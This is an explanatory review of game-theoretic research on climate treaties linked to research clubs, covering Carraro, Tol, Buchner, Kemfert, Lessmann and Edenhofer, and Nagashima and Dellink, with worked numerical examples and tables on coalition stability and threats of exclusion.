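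For treaties without a research club, the evidence favours exclusive membership. In *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, Finus and Rundshagen (2009) studied coalitions that benefit outsiders, as emissions cuts do. They found that agreements are easier to sustain if joining requires consent, and easier still if more members must agree. A consent rule prevents countries from moving from a demanding coalition to a less demanding one without permission. *The Effect of Membership Rules and Voting Schemes...* reports the same ranking from a model of twelve world regions. Exclusive membership was better than open membership for both welfare and the environment, and unanimous consent was better than majority consent.

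Yi and Shin similarly find that when research largely leaks to outsiders, exclusive membership produces more concentrated coalitions and more research, though a coalition of all firms is rare whether membership is exclusive or open. The case for open entry therefore applies mainly to research that members can keep to themselves, which is also the kind that can keep countries in a climate treaty. In a linked agreement, requiring members' consent to admit newcomers may help the treaty but shrink the research club.

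Carraro went further in 1998 and warned that linkage might reduce the number of signatories. That cannot happen in the six-country example, because three countries sign without a club and members would want at least four, however large the multiplier on the competitive advantage. In other settings, the preferred club could be smaller than the original treaty. If countries differ, they may also disagree over whom to exclude.

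### The linked coalition is never larger than the research club

Carraro and Siniscalco assumed that the two agreements were linked. Carraro and Marchiori asked whether countries would choose to link them. In their three-stage game, countries vote on whether to link the agreements, then decide what to sign, then set their policies. Membership is open throughout.

As before, payoffs are additive, meaning that a country's payoff from the linked agreement is the sum of what it would get from two separate agreements of the same size. This assumes that the research does not affect abatement. If the club's research instead halved its members' abatement costs, five members in the six-country example would each abate 10 units instead of 5, and the country outside would benefit from the additional 25 units without paying for them. Adding the two payoffs would miss this increased incentive to free-ride.

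With additivity, Carraro and Marchiori can compare the sizes of the coalitions. Let k_A be the stable size of the abatement treaty alone, k_R that of the research club alone, and k_L that of the linked agreement. Their Proposition 1, the limit on linked coalitions mentioned earlier, states that

k_L ≤ k_R.

The proof starts from the inequality for linked agreements. When linkage does its job, k_L is greater than k_A, and members would gain by free-riding on abatement. They stay only if leaving the research club would cost them something, so that

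P_R(k_L) > Q_R(k_L−1).

A country in a research club of size k_L does better by staying than by leaving, even if the club has nothing to do with the climate. Members would rather leave a research club larger than k_R, so k_L cannot exceed k_R.

This last step assumes that if a research club is too large to be stable, every larger club is unstable too. Carraro and Marchiori draw their payoff curves this way, with a single crossing point. If the curves crossed several times, the stable size would not be unique and the proof would need more care.

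When every country wants to join the research club, k_R equals n and the proposition imposes no limit. It matters when some countries would stay out even if joining did not oblige them to cut emissions. A climate treaty cannot attract more members to such a club, because under open membership it only gives countries another reason to leave.

The proposition can fail under exclusive membership, where members control entry. In the example with a v of 1.6 and a multiplier of 2, the research payoff alone is 16.8 in a club of four, 14.4 in a club of five and 8 in a club of six. Members of a separate research club would therefore stop at four, while members of the linked coalition would stop at five because a fifth country also brings its abatement. Tying the club to the treaty can thus make members more willing to admit others.

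### Would countries vote to link the agreements?

Carraro and Marchiori require a unanimous vote for linkage, since it is a rule countries set before negotiations begin. They also assume countries are so cautious that each votes for linkage only if the worst payoff it could get with linkage is higher than the best it could get without it.

Take research that is a perfect club good, by which they mean that outsiders get so little of it that every country would join the club on its own. Without linkage, the best position is to belong to the research club and free-ride on the climate treaty, which pays Q_A(k_A) + P_R(n). With linkage, the worst position is usually that of a member, who bears the cost of abatement and gets P_A(k_L) + P_R(k_L). Countries therefore vote for linkage if

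P_A(k_L) − Q_A(k_A) > P_R(n) − P_R(k_L).

On the left, P_A(k_L) is what a country gets from abatement as a member of the enlarged treaty, and Q_A(k_A) is what it would get by free-riding on the small treaty. On the right, P_R(n) is a member's research payoff when all n countries share, and P_R(k_L) is its payoff when only the signatories of the linked agreement do. The right side is what a member loses by having fewer research partners. If the research payoff is hump-shaped, this loss can be negative, since members may do better in the smaller club.

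The six-country example without competition between firms shows how strict the test is.

| Value of each partner, v | Linked coalition, k_L | Worst payoff with linkage | Best payoff without linkage | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 8.5 | against |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 11 | for |
| 1.5 | 6 | 20 | 13.5 | for |

When v is 0.5, linkage would add a fourth signatory, but countries would vote it down. A member of the linked agreement would get 4.5 from abatement and 1.5 from research. Without linkage, a free-rider on the three-country treaty gets 6 from abatement and 2.5 from a research club of all six.

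That result depends heavily on the assumed caution. Because the countries are identical and do not know in advance who will sign, they might compare average payoffs instead. With a v of 0.5, the average is 6.5 without linkage and 8 with it, so every country would vote for linkage. The condition is therefore better read as a test of whether linkage is safe for everyone than as a forecast of how governments would vote. In the published version, Carraro and Marchiori note that majority voting would make the conditions less restrictive, while the added cost of negotiating two issues together would make them harder to meet.

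The condition changes when an outsider to the linked agreement is worse off than a member. The worst payoff is then the outsider's, and countries vote for linkage if

Q_A(k_L) − Q_A(k_A) > P_R(n) − Q_R(k_L).

The left side is what a free-rider gains from more countries abating. The right side is a member's research payoff in the full club minus any research benefit that reaches an outsider to the linked agreement.

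Carraro and Marchiori apply this second condition when the linked payoff is hump-shaped and all countries sign, as in the example with a v of 1.6. The condition then refers to an outsider's position that no country occupies. It is simpler to compare the payoffs countries would actually get. Each gets 20.5 with linkage and at most 14 without it (6 from free-riding on the treaty and 8 from the research club), so countries vote in favour of linkage.

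The vote goes the other way if members can refuse entry, a case outside Carraro and Marchiori's model. Five countries would then form the linked coalition, and the excluded sixth would do worst, with a payoff of 20. Without linkage, the research club would stop at four members, and a member that free-rode on the climate treaty would get 6 + 16.8 = 22.8. Comparing 20 with 22.8, a cautious country would vote against linkage, even though the average payoff is 22 with it and 15.2 without.

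## 1998–2005: unequal countries and the threat of exclusion

When countries are identical, members who want a smaller club need only decide how many to admit. Real countries differ in size, wealth and research, so members must also decide which countries to admit. Michele Botteon and Carraro examined this problem in *Strategies for environmental negotiations* (1998), a chapter on linked agreements among unequal countries.

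### Disagreement over whom to admit

The chapter's main result, which Carraro summarises in the OECD paper, is that members may disagree about whom to leave out. One country may want two partners who would rather work with a fourth country, which prefers a different group. The countries would then have to vote on who belongs, and the vote may have no equilibrium. They could sign no agreement, even though at least one coalition would have been stable.

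In an invented example with three countries, A benefits most from B's research, B from C's, and C from A's. In a club of two, a country gets 3 if its partner is the one whose research benefits it most, and 2 otherwise. In a club of all three, each gets only 1, because members' firms have no outsiders left to undercut. A country outside the club gets 0.

The club of three is stable under open membership, since a country that leaves gets 0 instead of 1. But if countries can choose their partners, any two do better by dropping the third. Suppose A and B drop C. B then gets 2 but could get 3 with C, which is alone and accepts. Once B and C have paired up, C gets 2 but could get 3 with A, which is now alone and also accepts. A then gets 2 but could get 3 with B, so A and B pair up again and the cycle repeats. Identical countries cannot cycle like this, because it makes no difference to them which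 partners they have.

Differences between countries complicate a climate treaty even without a research club. Botteon and Carraro (1998), in *Environmental Coalitions with Heterogeneous Countries*, modelled bargaining over carbon dioxide among five world regions. Countries that differ need a rule for dividing the gains other than the equal split available to identical countries, and Carraro reports results for two such rules. Nash bargaining picks the division that maximizes the product of the members' gains over what each would have without an agreement. The Shapley value gives each member its contribution to the coalition, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined.

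The choice of rule can decide which regions sign. In one case with leakage, only North America and the European Union sign under Nash bargaining, while Eastern Europe and Russia also sign under the Shapley value. If Japan, North America and the European Union have signed, payments between countries attract no other region under Nash bargaining unless those three have first committed to cooperate. Under the Shapley value, payments can bring in all five regions without that commitment. Regions could also disagree about which rule to use, since they fare differently under each.

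### Would members shut out a free-rider?

In *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan (2000) objected that members of a linked agreement might not carry out the threat to withhold research, because excluding a country would hurt them too. The threat is credible only if members would rather exclude a free-rider than share research with it.

In the simplest version of the six-country example, the threat of exclusion is never credible. Suppose each research partner is worth 1.6, and one country stops cooperating on emissions but asks to stay in the research club. The other five each get 8 from abatement whether or not they exclude it. If they keep it in the club, each has five research partners, worth another 8, for a total of 16. If they exclude it, each has four partners and a total of 14.4. Each therefore loses 1.6 by excluding the free-rider.

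Competition between firms can reverse this. The table shows the payoff to each of the other five countries after adding the competitive advantage from the earlier example, m(k−1)(6−k). It covers three values of the multiplier m, which reflects how closely firms compete.

| What happens to the sixth country | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cuts emissions and shares research | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
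| It free-rides and loses access to the club | 14.4 | 18.4 | 22.4 |
| It free-rides and stays in the club | 16 | 16 | 16 |

When m is 0, the five would tolerate the sixth country's free-riding. When m is 2, they would shut it out even if it cut its emissions, because they prefer a club of five. Linkage works as Carraro and Siniscalco intended only between these extremes. When m is 1, the five welcome the sixth country if it cuts emissions and exclude it if it does not. It signs, because it gets 20.5 inside the agreement and 20 outside. In this example the threat works for any m between 0.4 and about 1.5, so it fails if rivalry among members is too weak or too strong.

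The threat of exclusion is weakest against the country whose research the others need most. Suppose that firms do not compete and that one of the six countries has far better laboratories than the rest. Its research is worth 4 to each partner, and every other country's research is worth 1. The leading country would lose research worth 5 by leaving but gain 7.5 from free-riding, so it leaves. Any other country would lose research worth 8, so it stays. If the remaining five shut the leading country out, each of them loses research worth 4.

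### When the club shares only ways to cut emissions

Carraro and Siniscalco's research made production cheaper as well as cleaner. Tol and colleagues instead studied technology whose only purpose is to reduce emissions. Countries in their model improve it through experience, so a country that abates more learns more. The cost of abatement, as a share of income, is

αR²/H.

R is the fraction of its emissions that a country cuts, H is the stock of knowledge, and α is a constant. In each period, a country's abatement multiplies H by (1+R)^ω, where ω measures how fast the country learns. If α is 2 and H is 1, cutting emissions by a tenth costs 2 per cent of income. Doubling H would halve that cost.

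Tol and colleagues ran the model with a large coalition and one small country that is considering leaving. The coalition emits ten times as much as the small country and has an ω of 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the small country. If both cut emissions by a tenth and share what they learn, their knowledge grows by about 5 per cent per period. Without sharing, the small country's knowledge would grow by only 0.6 per cent.

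Losing access to the coalition's technology therefore hurts the small country, but not enough to keep it in the coalition. In the base case, the loss is a thousandth of what the country gains by free-riding. Tol and colleagues then varied the cost of abatement, the damage from climate change, the speed of learning and several other assumptions one at a time, and the loss never exceeded half a per cent of the gain. When they set all the assumptions to make exclusion hurt most, it reached about 3 per cent.

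The penalty is probably so small because a country that has stopped cooperating on emissions has little use for cheaper ways to cut them. Tol and colleagues similarly expect countries that are indifferent to climate change to be equally indifferent to carbon-saving technology. The penalty grows if abatement has local benefits such as cleaner air, since a free-rider then has its own reasons to abate. Depending on the size of these benefits, losing the technology takes away 7, 17 or 57 per cent of the gain from free-riding. Tol and colleagues consider the benefits that produce the highest figure unrealistically large, and even with benefits that large, a country does better by leaving.

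Exclusion also hurts the coalition. A country without good technology may abate less, which adds to climate change, and it loses little by withholding its own inventions in retaliation. Tol and colleagues conclude that the threat of exclusion is real, because exclusion hurts the country that leaves, but never credible. They find it more believable against a small country, which the coalition loses less by excluding. In their view, linkage deters free-riding "only a little bit", and only if exclusion follows automatically.

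In a related working paper, *Technology Development and Diffusion and Incentives to Abate Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Tol, Lise and colleagues explain that countries would prefer to cooperate on technology without cooperating on emissions, because only technology cooperation is in each country's own interest.

### Could shared research bring the United States back to Kyoto?

In March 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. In *Back to Kyoto?* (2002), Buchner, Carraro and colleagues asked whether the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union could reverse that decision by offering to share research.

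The United States had produced about 32 per cent of the industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Its departure also weakened the remaining countries' incentive to invest in cleaner technology. The protocol allowed countries to trade emission permits, and the price of permits would fall without the largest expected buyer. In earlier work, Buchner, Carraro and Igor Cersosimo had estimated that research spending in 2010 would be 9.7 per cent lower in the United States as a result, 8.3 per cent lower in the former Soviet Union, and less than 1 per cent lower in Japan and the European Union.

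#### The ETC-RICE model

Buchner and colleagues studied the offer with ETC-RICE, which extends William Nordhaus and Zili Yang's model of economic growth and climate change. It divides the world into six regions: the United States, the European Union, Japan, the former Soviet Union, China and the rest of the world. Each region decides how much to invest and how much to spend on research. Regions without a Kyoto target also choose how much to cut their emissions.

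Research adds to a region's stock of knowledge, which raises output and lowers emissions per unit of output. Some of this knowledge spills over to every region. The parameter β measures the extra share of world knowledge that members of the research club receive. A higher β means that an outsider misses more, as does higher excludability, e, though the two are different quantities. Buchner and colleagues tried six values of β from 0.10 to 1.50 but did not estimate which was realistic.

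Some of the model's assumptions favour linkage. It excludes trade in emission permits, for instance, because such trade would make Kyoto targets cheaper to meet and leave countries with less need for new technology. It also assumes that the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union meet their Kyoto targets from 2010 onwards, whatever the United States does. These three regions can leave the research club but not the climate agreement, so the model leaves out the possibility that they too might free-ride on emissions. China and the rest of the world stay outside both agreements.

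#### Gains from a linked agreement

A linked agreement makes the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union better off at every value of β. The United States gains only when β is 0.66 or higher, because it takes on the cost of abatement and contributes much of the research. At those values, none of the four regions would do better by leaving and losing the club's research.

The table gives each region's payoff from 1990 to 2050 when β is 0.66. Payoffs are total consumption, with later years counting for less. In every row, the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union meet their Kyoto targets.

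| Arrangement | United States | European Union | Japan | Former Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No region shares research; the US has no target | 22.5259 | 27.8559 | 12.1190 | 3.8860 |
| All four share research; the US meets its target | 22.5429 | 27.9862 | 12.1797 | 3.8879 |
| All four share research; the US has no target | 22.6366 | 27.9758 | 12.1761 or 12.1891 | 3.8876 |
| The other three share research without the US, which has no target | 22.3643 | 27.9313 | 12.1862 | 3.8869 |

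The linked agreement raises the American payoff by less than 0.1 per cent compared with no research cooperation. Being shut out would leave the United States about 0.8 per cent worse off than signing, so it would sign if it believed the threat. But its best outcome is to share research without cutting emissions to meet a target.

#### Why the threat was not credible

If the United States refuses its target, the European Union gets 27.9758 by sharing research with it anyway and 27.9313 by excluding it. The former Soviet Union also does better by sharing, so both would prefer to keep the United States in the club. The next table lists the partners that would rather exclude the United States at each value of β.

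| β | Prefer exclusion, 1990–2010 | Prefer exclusion, 1990–2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none |
| 0.20 | all three | Japan |
| 0.33 | none | former Soviet Union |
| 0.66 | all three | none |
| 1.00 | none | none |
| 1.50 | none | none |

For the period to 2050, the European Union does not prefer exclusion at any value of β, so the three never all prefer it. For the period to 2010, all three prefer it when β is 0.20 or 0.66, but at 0.20 the linked agreement would make the United States worse off. Therefore 0.66 is the only tested value at which the offer is attractive and the threat is credible, and only in the short run. This result is still weak evidence, because the Kyoto targets apply only from 2010 and payoffs up to that year include little of the cost of meeting them.

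Buchner and colleagues explain that the partners, above all the former Soviet Union, benefit much more from research cooperation than the United States does, and so lose more when it ends. The partners also value American research more than American abatement, they write. Their figures support the second point. When β is 0.66, the European Union would gain about 0.01 if the United States accepted its target, but would lose more than 0.04 by excluding it from research cooperation.

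The first point fits the figures less well. At the same β, moving from shared research without an American target to exclusion lowers the United States' payoff to 2050 by 1.2 per cent, the European Union's by about 0.16 per cent and the former Soviet Union's by about 0.02 per cent. But a threat of exclusion may not be credible even when the excluded country loses most, as long as the countries that must carry it out also lose.

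#### How reliable the results are

Two of the paper's tables give different figures for Japan's payoff to 2050 when β is 0.66 and the United States shares research without a target. One gives 12.1761 and the other 12.1891. Japan would get 12.1862 by excluding the United States, so it prefers exclusion if the lower figure is right and sharing if the higher one is. The tables also differ on the former Soviet Union's payoff when β is 1.50, and whether it prefers exclusion again depends on which figure is right. In both cases the lower figure fits better with the payoffs at neighbouring values of β, which suggests the higher one is a misprint. Neither discrepancy changes the overall conclusion, because the European Union prefers to share at every value of β.

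A more serious concern is that payoffs under exclusion vary erratically. As β increases, payoffs rise smoothly when all four regions share research, but when the other three exclude the United States, Japan's payoff to 2050 goes from 12.09 to 12.18, 11.98, 12.19, 12.11 and 12.07. These swings are often larger than the differences that determine whether exclusion is credible. The pattern has no obvious explanation in economic theory and may come from the way the computer solved the model. The American payoff under exclusion is just as irregular, so the finding that the United States would lose by leaving also deserves some caution.

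The general argument does not depend on the exact figures. The European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union want American research whether or not the United States cuts its emissions, and they would lose some of it by excluding the United States for refusing. Buchner and colleagues say they aimed to identify economic mechanisms, not to give precise estimates. In later models, whether the threat of exclusion is credible depends on the kind of research the club shares.

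### Research cooperation without emission limits

If countries would rather share research than exclude a free-rider, they could drop the emission targets and cooperate on research alone. Barrett proposed something similar in 2001, with joint funding for basic research and common standards to spread the resulting technologies. Carraro and Buchner returned to the idea in *Economic and Environmental Effectiveness of a Technology-based Climate Protocol* (2004) because countries have much less reason to free-ride on technological cooperation.

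Buchner and colleagues found that a research agreement among the United States, the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union would be profitable and stable when β was 0.20 or higher. But under this agreement, global emissions would be about 13 per cent higher in 2010 and 48 to 49 per cent higher in 2050 than if no region shared research and the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union met their Kyoto targets.

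In the model, research increases emissions by speeding up economic growth and reduces them by making production cleaner. Buchner and colleagues report that the growth effect is stronger. Some of the knowledge also spills over to China and the rest of the world, which then grow faster without any limit on their emissions.

Part of the increase, however, comes from the baseline, because moving from it to the research agreement means abandoning three regions' emission targets as well as sharing research. Buchner and colleagues acknowledge that this helps explain the large rise by 2050. The increase in 2010 also barely depends on β, going from 12.96 per cent when β is 0.10 to 13.13 per cent when it is 1.50. Much of the rise may therefore come from dropping the targets rather than from sharing research, although the comparison cannot separate the two. A better test would compare the research agreement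 with a world that had neither targets nor shared research.

Wider membership reduces the increase because production becomes cleaner in China and the rest of the world. If all six regions share research, emissions are about 2 per cent above the baseline in 2010 and about 10 per cent above in 2050. When the United States, the European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union combine shared research with emission targets, global emissions fall below the Kyoto target. In this model, shared research can help a climate agreement but does not replace one.

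The result also depends on treating all research as one activity. In ETC-RICE, research cannot target only cleaner energy, because the same stock of knowledge raises output and lowers emissions per unit of output. Buchner and colleagues considered separating research that raises output from research that lowers emissions, but they lacked the data. Their finding therefore applies to research in general and is weaker evidence about a club that shares only low-carbon technology.

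### Kemfert's more favourable result

*Climate Coalitions and International Trade* (Kemfert, 2004) reached a more hopeful conclusion. In its model calculations, a country like the United States has an incentive to join a climate coalition if the members cooperate on technological innovation, but trade restrictions against outsiders do not necessarily create one.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Buchner and colleagues also found that the United States would gain by joining when β was high enough. They rejected linkage because the partners would not carry out the exclusion. A country that would benefit from a linked agreement may still refuse it if it expects to receive the research anyway.

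The models also treat research differently. *Strategies to Induce Non-cooperating Countries to Join a Climate-policy Coalition* (Kemfert, 2006) describes WIAGEM, a model of the world economy with 11 trading regions and 14 sectors. In WIAGEM, research makes energy use more efficient, so a region can meet its emission target with less loss of output. The club's research is therefore directly useful to a country with a target. In ETC-RICE, research also raises output in general, which makes it valuable to countries that do not intend to cut emissions.

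WIAGEM includes two effects that limit the benefits of cooperation. Research spending takes money away from other investments and has diminishing returns. Knowledge also reaches outsiders through trade and capital flows. In the 2004 paper, these spillovers improved the economies and energy efficiency of countries that did not cooperate. Kemfert accepts that these spillovers make research cooperation less effective as a way to attract members.

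In one scenario in the 2006 paper, the United States cooperates on research and also receives a payment equal to what the Kyoto countries save on meeting their targets. Any gain to the United States would come partly from the payment, so the scenario could not isolate the effect of access to research. The paper concludes that the United States would most likely cooperate if developing countries also joined the coalition and benefited from technology transfer and emissions trading.

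### Linkage in actual agreements

Some environmental treaties penalize countries that stay outside, but they do so through trade. Kemfert cites the Montreal Protocol, the convention on trade in endangered species and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, all of which specify trade measures, usually against outsiders. The Montreal Protocol also provides for restrictions on goods that were made with ozone-depleting substances but no longer contain any. By 2006, no outsider had challenged a measure of this kind at the World Trade Organization.

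Such measures can tie a treaty to something that countries value more than the treaty. Kemfert reports that an earlier draft of Conconi and Perroni (2002) compared letting countries sign trade and environmental agreements separately with requiring them to sign both or neither. The draft found that linking the agreements had an ambiguous effect, but that it helped when the environmental stakes were small compared with the gains from trade.

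Two well-known partnerships on climate technology did not make access to research depend on cutting emissions. In 2005, Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which was voluntary and set no binding emission targets. Japan had a Kyoto target and cooperated on technology with the United States, which had rejected its own, much as one would expect from Buchner and colleagues' model. Governments that joined Mission Innovation in 2015 pledged to seek to double their public spending on clean-energy research, not to cut emissions.

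Tol and colleagues considered whether countries could create a pool of carbon-saving technologies that only cooperating countries could use, and answered "maybe". They thought world trade rules could allow one. But companies hold the patents, so governments cannot simply decide to share or withhold them. Firms in other countries also often copy patented inventions without permission. The United States developed much of the technology and was reluctant to cut emissions. Developing countries would gain most from lower emissions but had the least technology to offer in return.

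## 2008–2011: which kind of research is shared

Tol and colleagues studied countries that shared only ways to cut emissions, while research in the ETC-RICE model also raised output. Both studies doubted that a research club would work, but their models differed in so many ways that nobody could tell how much the kind of research mattered. Lessmann and Edenhofer (2011) put both kinds into one model in *Research cooperation and international standards in a model of coalition stability*. They found that sharing research that raises productivity draws more countries into a climate treaty than sharing research on cutting emissions.

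### A model with two kinds of research

Lessmann and Edenhofer (2008) had presented an earlier version under the same title at a conference in Bern. Each country in it produces output from capital K and labour L:

output = K^β × (A × L)^(1−β)

A is the productivity of labour, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. The country divides its output among consumption and three investments: in capital, in productivity research, which raises A, and in mitigation technology, whose stock is M. It chooses the mix that gives its people the most welfare over time, with later years counting for less. Its emissions are

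emissions = output × (1 + M)^(−ψ),

where ψ measures how effective the technology is. If ψ is 1, raising M from 0 to 1 halves the emissions from each unit of output. Emissions from all countries build up in the atmosphere and raise the temperature, which reduces output everywhere.

In Lessmann and Edenhofer's model, each country's effective knowledge is a weighted sum of every country's knowledge. Signing the treaty raises the weights that members put on one another's research, and outsiders get none of the extra benefit. Members share productivity research in one version of the model and mitigation technology in the other. To compare the two, Lessmann and Edenhofer measured the strength of the spillovers by the percentage they add to consumption. They report that shared research can lead to full cooperation and that productivity research is the stronger incentive.

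### Why mitigation research also helps the free-rider

The explanation lies in how sharing research affects the inside payoff, P(k), and the outside payoff, Q(k−1), which a member would get by leaving. Lessmann and Edenhofer found that sharing productivity research raises only the inside payoff. Sharing mitigation research raises both, because members with cheaper technology cut their emissions further, and a country that has left also benefits from those cuts.

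The six-country example can reproduce this pattern. Suppose that members share mitigation research, and that it divides the cost of abating any given amount by

g = 1 + s(k−1).

Each of a member's k−1 partners adds s to g. Outsiders get none of the technology, so excludability is complete. A member now abates gk units instead of k, and the payoffs become

P(k) = gk²/2 − k + 1/2

Q(k) = gk² − k.

In the table, s is 0.25, so research shared by all six countries cuts the cost of abatement by a factor of 2.25. For comparison, the table also includes a productivity club in which each partner is worth 1.5. Each pair of figures gives a member's payoff, followed by what it would get by leaving.

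| Members, k | No shared research | Productivity research | Mitigation research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 4.25 / 3 |
| 4 | 4.5 / 6 | 9 / 6 | 10.5 / 10.5 |
| 5 | 8 / 12 | 14 / 12 | 20.5 / 24 |
| 6 | 12.5 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 35 / 45 |

Sharing productivity research keeps all six countries in the treaty, while sharing mitigation research keeps only four. Mitigation research is worth far more to them, adding 22.5 to each country's payoff when all six are in the treaty, compared with 7.5 for productivity research. But it also adds 25 to what a country would get by leaving.

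Better mitigation research does not solve the problem. The gain from leaving a coalition of five is 4 − 2s, so a fifth country stays only if s is at least 2, which would make abatement nine times cheaper for the five members. The gain from leaving a coalition of six is 7.5 + 10s, which rises with s, so no amount of mitigation research can keep the last country in. If the technology came from a single laboratory and cut members' costs by the same factor whatever their number, the treaty would never have more than three signatories.

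Here, the combined payoff from the treaty and the club is no longer the sum of the two, because members can exclude outsiders from the technology but not from the benefits of the lower emissions it produces.

### Which technology members would withhold

The same mechanism affects whether members can credibly threaten to exclude outsiders from research cooperation. Lessmann and Edenhofer found that this threat is credible only if the research concerns productivity. If members withhold mitigation technology, outsiders emit more, which harms members.

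In the example, suppose that five countries have signed and s is 0.25. If they keep their technology from the sixth country, each gets 20.5. If they share it and get nothing in return, the sixth country abates 2.25 units instead of 1, each of the five gets 21.75, and the sixth gains only 0.625. Withholding the technology to punish the sixth country therefore lowers each member's payoff by 1.25, twice as much as it lowers the sixth country's.

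Withholding productivity research does not have this drawback. It may even reduce emissions, since a more productive outsider would produce more and so emit more. But members may still lose the excluded country's own research, which was the obstacle in ETC-RICE.

### Adding a technology standard

Lessmann and Edenhofer also tested a proposal from Barrett's 2003 book to combine joint research with international technology standards. The research would produce cleaner technology, and the standards would create demand for it. Barrett expected countries to agree on standards more easily than on emission cuts. A country gains by using the same equipment as its neighbours, costs fall as manufacturers produce more of it, and a standard can work like a trade ban on goods that do not meet it.

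In the model, a standard is a limit on emissions per unit of output, set below the level that countries would choose without any agreement, and every country adopts it. Lessmann and Edenhofer found that a standard helps draw countries into the treaty only when members also share research. Without shared research, the coalition is small and its members behave much like outsiders, so the standard affects both about equally. The coalition is larger when members share research, and they already cut their emissions deeply, so the standard mainly constrains outsiders and makes staying out less attractive.

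In the six-country example, a standard could require each country to abate two units. An outsider would choose to abate only one. The second unit brings it a benefit of 1 and costs it 1.5, so the standard makes it 0.5 worse off. Members of any coalition of two or more already meet the standard. The gain from leaving a coalition of four therefore falls from 1.5 to 1, but without a club the fourth country would still leave. With a productivity club and a v of 1.4, five countries sign without the standard and all six sign with it. A standard of three units would keep a fourth country in the treaty even without a club, but outsiders would have to abate three times as much as they would choose to.

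Standards alone can reduce emissions to the optimal level and beyond in Lessmann and Edenhofer's model, but they never achieve the highest possible welfare. They become efficient when combined with shared research. Lessmann and Edenhofer therefore suggest that countries could negotiate standards separately, which would encourage them to join the climate treaty without making it more complicated. The weak point is the assumption that every country adopts the standard. A country that would free-ride on a treaty might also refuse a standard if it would lose more than it gains. Barrett's reasons for expecting agreement also apply better to some technologies than to others.

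### Smaller coalitions in the STACO model

*Technology Spillovers and Stability of International Climate Coalitions* (Nagashima and Dellink, 2007) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It used STACO ("stability of coalitions"), a model from Wageningen University in the Netherlands that divides the world into twelve regions with different abatement costs and different damage from climate change. Regions decide once whether to sign, and then how much to abate in each year from 2011 to 2110. Signatories trade emission permits with one another, so a region with cheap abatement, such as China, can earn money by selling them. Any member can block a newcomer.

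Shared technology lowers the cost of abatement and nothing else. Each region has a technology score, which is higher the less carbon dioxide it emits per dollar of output. Japan scores highest, followed by the fifteen countries that belonged to the European Union before its enlargement in 2004. The scores of all regions add up to 1 in 2110. In the scenario closest to a research club, the cost of a further unit of abatement falls each year by

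0.01 × (the scores of all regions) + 0.005 × (the scores of the other members).

Every region gets the first part, but only signatories get the second. Nagashima and Dellink had little evidence for choosing the two coefficients, so they assumed values for both and later varied the second coefficient.

They checked all 4,084 possible coalitions in four scenarios. The table shows how many were stable, together with the results for the coalition of the United States and China, which produced the highest global payoff in each scenario. Payoffs are net present values, which give less weight to later years.

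| Who learns from whom | Stable coalitions | Global payoff, US and China (billion dollars) | Carbon dioxide stock in 2110, US and China (billion tonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No region learns from others | 13 | 6,705 | 1,436.3 |
| Every region learns from all regions | 13 | 7,560 | 1,425.7 |
| Members also learn more from one another | 14 | 7,584 | 1,425.4 |
| Outsiders also learn a little from members | 11 | 7,590 | 1,425.3 |

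No stable coalition in these scenarios has more than three regions. Sharing research among members makes one more coalition stable, that of Japan, the European Union and the "dynamic Asian economies", which Japan would otherwise leave. When outsiders also learn from members, three coalitions of two regions are no longer stable, because the European Union, China or India wants to join them and the members would agree. The enlarged coalitions are not stable either.

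Members-only research hardly changes the incentive to stay in the coalition. When progress reaches every region, the United States would lose 107 billion dollars by leaving its coalition with China, and China would lose 239 billion. Adding members-only research raises these losses to 109 and 242 billion. The effect is larger for Japan, whose gain from joining the pair rises from 87 to 101 billion, but the United States and China would refuse to admit Japan because a larger coalition would require them to cut emissions too much.

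Nagashima and Dellink then raised the members-only coefficient in steps to ten times its original value. This produced larger coalitions, but none had more than four regions. The largest combined Japan, the European Union and the dynamic Asian economies with either the former Soviet Union or the group of remaining countries. A coalition of only the United States and China remained stable throughout and still did more for the climate than any other stable coalition.

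Other changes to the assumptions made little difference. In one test, each region learned only from the most advanced member, on the theory that the best technology makes the others redundant. Further tests changed how technology was scored and how it altered the cost curve. These changes affected which pairs and trios formed, but no coalition of four or more appeared. Coalitions stayed small even when members could not block newcomers. Under this open-membership rule, only two pairs were stable, the European Union with China and Japan with India.

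In these scenarios, technology improves at a rate that does not depend on how much regions abate or invest. Nagashima (2010), in *Game-theoretic analysis of international climate agreements*, instead let regions invest in research to make their own abatement cheaper. *International Climate Agreements under Induced Technological Change* (Nagashima, Weikard and colleagues, 2011) also studies such investment. In the 2010 thesis, signatories invested and abated much more when they cooperated, which raised payoffs around the world. Because outsiders shared in the benefit, fewer coalitions were internally stable, and the number fell further as research became more productive. In the six-country example, the last country's gain from leaving likewise rises with s.

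### What explains the disagreement

According to Nagashima's later project report, *The impact of international technology-oriented agreement on the international climate coalition* (2018), Lessmann and Edenhofer attributed the difference to how each model represents spillovers and to the numbers it uses, and added that the kind of research might also matter. Nagashima's literature review supports that suggestion. Studies of productivity research tend to find a large effect on participation, sometimes large enough to bring in every country, while studies of research on abatement costs find a limited one.

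But the kind of research cannot be the whole explanation, because mitigation research also raises participation in Lessmann and Edenhofer's model, though less effectively. The size of the members-only benefit probably matters as much. In STACO no region's technology score exceeds about 0.2, so at the original coefficient even Japan's entry lowers its partners' costs by at most an extra 0.1 per cent a year. When the United States and China form a coalition, progress that reaches every region adds 855 billion dollars to the global payoff, and sharing among members adds another 24 billion. Lessmann and Edenhofer, by contrast, made spillovers stronger until full cooperation became possible. Neither study establishes how strong spillovers would be in practice.

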